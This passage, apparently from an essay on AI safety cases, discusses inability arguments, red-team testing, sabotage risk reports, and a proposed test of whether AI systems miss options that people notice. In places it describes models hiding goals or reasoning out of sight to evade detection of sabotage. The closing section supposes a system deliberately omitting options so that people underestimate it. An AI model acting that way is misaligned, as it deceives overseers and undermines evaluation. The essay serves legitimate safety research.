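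1. A red team, meaning people who take the part of an attacker, lists the strategies by which the system or its users could cause a catastrophe.
2. The team designs test tasks that the system would have to manage in order to carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the tasks even after developers train it to do them.
4. The developers show that this training would have brought out the ability if it existed, and that the system won't acquire it later.
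5. They also show that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the system and its users are.

The third step helps distinguish a system that lacks an idea from one that can't use it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that people do the task themselves and train the system on their demonstrations. This gives the system the idea, so if it still fails, the reason isn't just an oversight. A system that has merely never thought of a plan becomes dangerous as soon as someone suggests it or the system finds it by chance. If the system can't carry out the plan even with demonstrations, it is much safer, although it might succeed by a method the demonstrators didn't think of.

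The fifth step depends on what the red team notices. Clymer and colleagues concede that "Red teams will inevitably miss threat vectors", so they ask only that the team be competitive with the system and its users. The red team has some advantages over a restricted system. The team knows about safeguards that the system doesn't, can try one attack after another, and can use AI itself. But a system with superhuman abilities might come up with plans that the team never considered, much as strong Go players missed KataGo's weakness with rings for years.

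Developers can leave room for such oversights by showing that a system is far from dangerous. Clymer and colleagues cited GPT-2, an early language model so weak that no plausible trick would have made it capable of a catastrophe. They expected the argument to fail for much stronger systems, because one that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities the argument has to rule out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that early safety cases would rely on systems lacking dangerous abilities and later ones would need other arguments.

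### Inability arguments in 2026

Documents from 2026 show this change under way. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests, and that it was too weak at reasoning out of sight to keep working out complex sabotage plans undetected. Both claims could be true even if the model thought of sabotage.

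Anthropic was less confident that the model couldn't automate AI research, and called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule this out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. On one test of speeding up a program, the model did more than twice as well with new supporting software as with the standard software. The standard software had greatly understated what the model could do because the people running the test hadn't yet thought of a better set-up.

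In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk of catastrophe from the model's own misconduct was very low. But METR was uncertain whether the model was really unable to hide its goals, and thought a small staff survey wouldn't reliably reveal dangerous new abilities. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is reassuring about common failures, but it is weaker evidence about an action that a model thinks of only once in a very large number of sessions.

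By July, Anthropic was relying on its model's limits for some dangers and on safeguards for others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still claims that the model can't replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon, and that it isn't close to replacing the company's own researchers. For known kinds of weapon, Anthropic now assumes that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, instead of trying to rule this out, and relies on filters, access controls and other protections. The company notes that once these protections are in place, the model's exact abilities matter less.

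In August, OpenAI said that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of its models' growing capabilities. It paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

If systems become too complex for people to check, developers may have to rely on AI advisers to notice hazards. Clymer and colleagues would require the advisers to be at least as reliable as human decision-makers, which is a much lower standard than never missing anything. Suppose human reviewers notice each of 100 independent hazards with probability 0.9 and an AI adviser notices each with probability 0.99. The adviser would find all 100 about 37 per cent of the time, and the reviewers almost never would. If their misses are unrelated, the two together would find all 100 about 90 per cent of the time. If the reviewers stopped looking because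 the adviser was so good, that chance would fall back to 37 per cent.

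## How to test whether a system misses what people notice

The detection rates in these examples are hypothetical, and a developer who wants to rely on an AI adviser would need real ones. A laboratory could estimate them by giving people and the system the same situations and comparing the options each comes up with. Researchers have tried several parts of such a test, though usually for other purposes.

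### Comparing two lists

The test could go like this:

1. Researchers write a few hundred new situations like Ana's cancelled train. People and the system get the same background information about each.
2. For each situation, twenty people spend five minutes alone listing every option they can think of. None of them has seen the system's answers.
3. The system makes its own list and names the option it would choose.
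4. An assistant rewrites all the options in the same plain style and shuffles them. Judges who don't know where an option came from decide which descriptions refer to the same plan, and score each plan out of ten.
5. The researchers calculate coverage, the share of the human options that the system also listed. They do this once for all the options and once for the valuable ones, say those that score at least 8.
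6. They show the system each valuable option it missed and ask for its assessment.

The researchers need to measure the system's coverage of all the options people name and its coverage of the valuable ones. Suppose twenty people name 25 options for Ana, four of them valuable. One system lists only 15 of the 25 but includes all four valuable ones, so the ten it misses do Ana little harm. Another lists 24 but leaves out the coach, one of the valuable four, so it covers 96 per cent of all the options but only 75 per cent of the valuable ones. Comparing the system's choice with the best human option would also test the performance claim.

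The test situations have to stay private. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model that had never solved a simple puzzle did well on it after being trained on examples. The car wash question also became much less useful as a test once it was public.

### Why people must write their lists first

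An option can look obvious as soon as someone names it. This is a familiar problem in patent law. Inventors can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, but judges and juries see the invention before they decide whether it was obvious.

Gregory Mandel tested hindsight bias in law students, in an experiment described in *Not So Obvious after All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012). One group read about a technical problem and the existing technology, then said whether a solution would be obvious. Another group read the same material plus a short description of the inventor's solution. Far more of the second group called it obvious. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reports that jury instructions warning explicitly against hindsight did not reduce the effect.

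Lunney and Johnson dispute what this means for patent law. They argue that knowing about the invention may sometimes make a decision about obviousness more accurate. Their objection doesn't affect the test described here, which depends on what people think of before they see an answer.

Mandel's later article *The Non-Obvious Problem* gives Post-it notes as an example of an invention that was hard to think of but easy to make once someone had. An HIV vaccine is the opposite, easy to think of but hard to make. Hindsight is most misleading with ideas like the Post-it note. If a system missed such an idea and researchers then asked people whether they would have noticed it, many would sincerely say yes. The system would then seem to have overlooked something obvious, even if none of those people would have listed it beforehand.

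### Matching ideas and asking for them

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) measured something close to coverage for product ideas. They started with 200 ideas from people for products that college students could buy for less than $50. They then had GPT-4o generate up to 1,000 ideas and used software to find the AI idea closest in meaning to each human one. The software scores the distance between two texts, with 0 for the closest possible match.

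As the number of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a human idea to its nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478, and it was still falling at 1,000. For the human idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711, so some human ideas remained far from anything the model produced.

However, the distance between two descriptions doesn't show whether they refer to the same idea. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people word similar ideas differently, while language models describe different ideas in uniform language. Software that measures distance may therefore exaggerate the gap between people and models, so the test uses judges who match plans by meaning.

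The unmatched ideas may also have been poor. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked potential customers what they would buy, GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as human ideas to rank in the top tenth.

The way researchers ask for ideas also makes a large difference. Terwiesch and colleagues scored sets of ideas for variety, and the human set scored 0.773. GPT-4o scored 0.679 when it listed many ideas in one session, but only 0.452 when each idea came from a separate session, probably because it couldn't see what it had already suggested. When they asked it to answer as various randomly generated people, such as a nursing student who works nights, it scored 0.757. A laboratory that tried only separate sessions would blame the model for many misses that a different request would have prevented.

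Asking a system for more ideas in the same way may not turn up many new ones. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a model produced 4,000 research ideas on a topic, but only about 200 were distinct.

### Estimating the options nobody named

The people in the test will miss some options too. Researchers can estimate how many by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more. If most of the second catch is marked, the lake probably doesn't hold many other fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in a large computer program.

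Suppose one group names 30 options for Ana, a second group working separately names 24, and 18 options are on both lists. The second group found 18 of the first group's 30, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the options there are, the total is 24/0.6 = 40. In general, if the lists contain *a* and *b* options and share *m*, the estimate is

*a* × *b* / *m*.

The two groups named 36 different options, so about four remain that neither group named. If the system listed 33 of the 36, it covered 92 per cent of the options the groups named. It could have covered from 83 to 93 per cent of all 40, depending on how many of the other four it found.

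*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the simple version of this method. The set of things to be found must stay the same, each must have an equal chance of being found, the two searches must be independent, and the matching must be free of errors. If the judges failed to match three of Ana's 18 shared options, the estimate would rise from 40 to 48.

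Options don't all have the same chance of being found. Suppose there are 60 options, and each group names each of the 20 obvious ones with probability 0.9 and each of the 40 obscure ones with probability 0.15. On average, each group will name 24 options, and about 17 will be on both lists, so the groups will find about 31 between them. The formula then gives a total of about 34, which suggests that the groups missed about three options when they missed about 29. Webster and Kemp (2012) calculate in *Estimating Omissions from Searches* that the usual estimates are often too small even when the assumptions hold.

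The method also can't count options that nobody in either group could have thought of. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) applies a similar calculation to a model's repeated ideas and notes the same limit. Its result is an estimate of how many ideas one way of prompting the model can produce, not how many exist.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the system lists every valuable option that people noticed in 300 situations. If it missed something in 1 per cent of such situations, the chance of it missing nothing in all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. So the researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. This assumes they drew the situations at random from the kind the system will meet in use.

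Lower rates take far more work to establish. To show in the same way that the system misses something in fewer than one situation in 10,000, the researchers would need about 30,000 situations without a miss. If twenty people each spent five minutes on every situation, listing options would take 50,000 hours in total, compared with 500 for the smaller test.

Testing a system on random situations also reveals little about how it will perform when an opponent chooses them. If a blind spot affects one situation in a thousand, a test of 300 random situations has a 74 per cent chance of missing it. An opponent who knows about the blind spot can produce such a situation every time, as people did with rings of stones in Go.

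Nezhurina and colleagues found that changing only the numbers in a puzzle can affect whether a model solves it. They told models that Alice has a certain number of brothers and sisters, and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was right almost every time in 60 attempts with one pair of numbers, but almost always wrong with another. Its average score across all the pairs would hide this difference, but anyone who had tried a few could pick the one it did worst on. Later reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 did better, though their results still varied a great deal with the numbers.

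### Finding where an option got lost

When a system misses a valuable option, the researchers can suggest it to find out why. If System B immediately ranks the coach above the hired car once it is suggested, it had only failed to generate the option. If System A still rates the coach at 4, its problem is evaluation. A system that needs an explanation of what a coach is lacked the concept.

Some systems will approve almost anything a user suggests, so the researchers should also suggest options that the judges scored badly. Suppose the system missed 40 valuable options and approves 30 of them when the researchers suggest them. If it approves only two of 40 bad ones, it can evaluate these options and had not thought of the good ones. If it approves 25 of the bad ones, the researchers can learn very little from its approval.

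The researchers should also read everything the system wrote before its final answer, because the answer may leave out something the system noticed. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested this with 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair had a solution, and the other differed only in one value or assumption that made it impossible. Two independent methods of calculation confirmed the solution to the first and the impossibility of the second. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

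One group of problems concerned a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. In the flawed version of one problem, a gauge showed the left end moving down by 2.84 millimetres, although the other figures meant it must rise by 3.49. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but calculated the answer without the gauge reading and reported the problem as solved. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the reading with its own analysis and wrongly concluded that they agreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the reading without questioning it.

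Fourteen models took the test. Three recent ones, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject a flawed problem in 12 of their 90 replies. But they mentioned the flaw in all 12, and in 11 they answered a corrected version of the problem. A researcher who read only the last line of each reply would have counted all 12 as oversights.

Eight of the 12 involved the beam and the gauge, where an engineer might also reasonably ignore a suspicious reading. Yang and Wang used AI raters to decide from each reply what the model had noticed, and no human expert has checked those ratings. Still, readers can see from the quoted replies that Fable 5.1 had found the contradiction.

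Yang and Wang later retested four models with a different answer form. They replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, old form | New form | Valid problems solved, old form | New form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 | 30 | 29 | 25 |
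| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 | 15 | 11 | 7 |

The new form made the models much more likely to reject flawed problems, but three of the four then solved fewer of the valid ones. The form may have prompted the models to check for flaws, as well as giving them a way to report those they had already noticed. This is probably what happened with Opus 4.8, which hadn't mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier failures.

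The retest also showed how much a result can change from one run to the next. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs with the old form, but rejected only 12 in the fourth. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or the model's answers vary that much. A laboratory would need to repeat its tests on a version of the system it knows hasn't changed.

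### Asking experts who know the problem

Twenty people with five minutes each can't judge a plan for a research project. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead used reviewers who had already researched the same questions. They took the questions from two unpublished papers, so that an AI agent couldn't look up the results. For each question, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of computing credit, and powerful processors for its experiments. The original researchers then reviewed what it wrote as if for a leading conference.

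Both reviewers rejected the work, giving scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, partly because the agent had skipped steps that an expert would have tried. David Africa reviewed a paper on controlling a chatbot's personality traits by adjusting its parameters. He wanted the agent to take the traits from an established theory of personality and to include a comparison with a model trained on general instructions. Viet Nguyen reviewed a paper on detecting when a program's predictions have become unreliable because its data have changed. Nguyen asked for more tests on real data that had changed over time, since plenty exist, and wondered why the agent had rewritten a rival method whose code was public.

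But the reviewers also objected to the writing and the reasoning. Nguyen's main complaint was that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work. The agents had often already received the same criticisms from AI reviewers, to whom they had to submit their drafts. For example, these reviewers told them that the traits were hand-picked and that six failed measures didn't prove a general claim. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So they had been told about these flaws and still didn't find or carry out a better plan.

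The agents' early ideas were better. Both reviewers said the first hypotheses resembled their own initial approaches, which suggests fairly good coverage at that stage, although nobody measured it. The agents then dropped those ideas after small experiments and didn't look for others, even though they had spent less than half of their computing credit.

Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol with different supporting software. The model found and used a real dataset that had changed over time, which the first agent had largely neglected to do, but it repeated most of the other mistakes.

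A laboratory could copy much of this method, but should ask the experts to list the steps they would try before they read anything by the system. Africa and Nguyen named the missing steps after months of work on the same questions and after reading the agent's paper, so hindsight may have made those steps look more obvious than they were. Kirgis and colleagues used a similar precaution when they surveyed twelve collaborators about their expectations before sharing any results. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents solved nearly all their technical problems unaided.

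The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. They published the reviews so that others could check their conclusions.

### Which results would favour each view

To find out whether greater intelligence eliminates misses, the laboratory would have to repeat the test on several generations of systems, giving each one different amounts of computing time. Each round would need new situations, because developers may have fixed the failures from the last one. Retrained Go programs, for example, beat the old attacks but lost to new ones.

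The table gives invented miss rates for a present system and three possible successors.

| System | Old situations | New situations | Situations chosen by an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Successor 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Successor 2 | 0.5% | 9% | 60% |
| Successor 3 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 55% |

Successor 1 has almost no misses left, even when somebody searches for them, as people who expect a superintelligence to be efficient would predict. Successor 2 no longer makes the mistakes people found but makes others just as often, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of strange intelligence would lead us to expect. Successor 3 would seem almost perfect in normal use but still be easy to defeat, like KataGo.

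Giving a system more computing time helps to explain why it missed an option. If it finds the option after an hour but not after a minute, it had stopped looking too soon, and faster hardware would help. If a thousand times as much computing makes no difference, the system is probably searching in the wrong places or misjudging what it finds.

The existing results don't clearly favour either side. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 of Yang and Wang's flawed problems, whereas some older models rejected hardly any. This suggests that misses disappear as models become more capable. But even if the 30 problems were a random sample, a perfect score would only show that the miss rate is below about 10 per cent, and nobody designed the problems to fool these three models in particular.

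### What these tests can't show about a superintelligence

If the miss rate fell from 8 per cent to 4 and then to 2 over three generations of systems, we still couldn't tell whether it would keep falling towards zero or level off at 1 per cent. A superintelligence might also have a different design, with gaps that no earlier system had. If every present system kept missing options, that would be only weak evidence about a machine that could study its own failures far better than its developers can.

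The judges would also become less useful as systems improved. They could still check whether a list includes the coach. But if a system omitted the coach and proposed a plan too complicated for them to follow, they couldn't tell whether it had overlooked something or found something better. They could carry out the plan and see what happens, if failure would be harmless.

A system could also leave options out on purpose. If it recognised the test and wanted people to underestimate it, it could omit the plans it intended to use, and its list would look the same as one from a system that had never thought of them. A gap in the list therefore wouldn't by itself show that the system had missed anything, though researchers could look for signs of deliberate omission in its written reasoning or internal activity.
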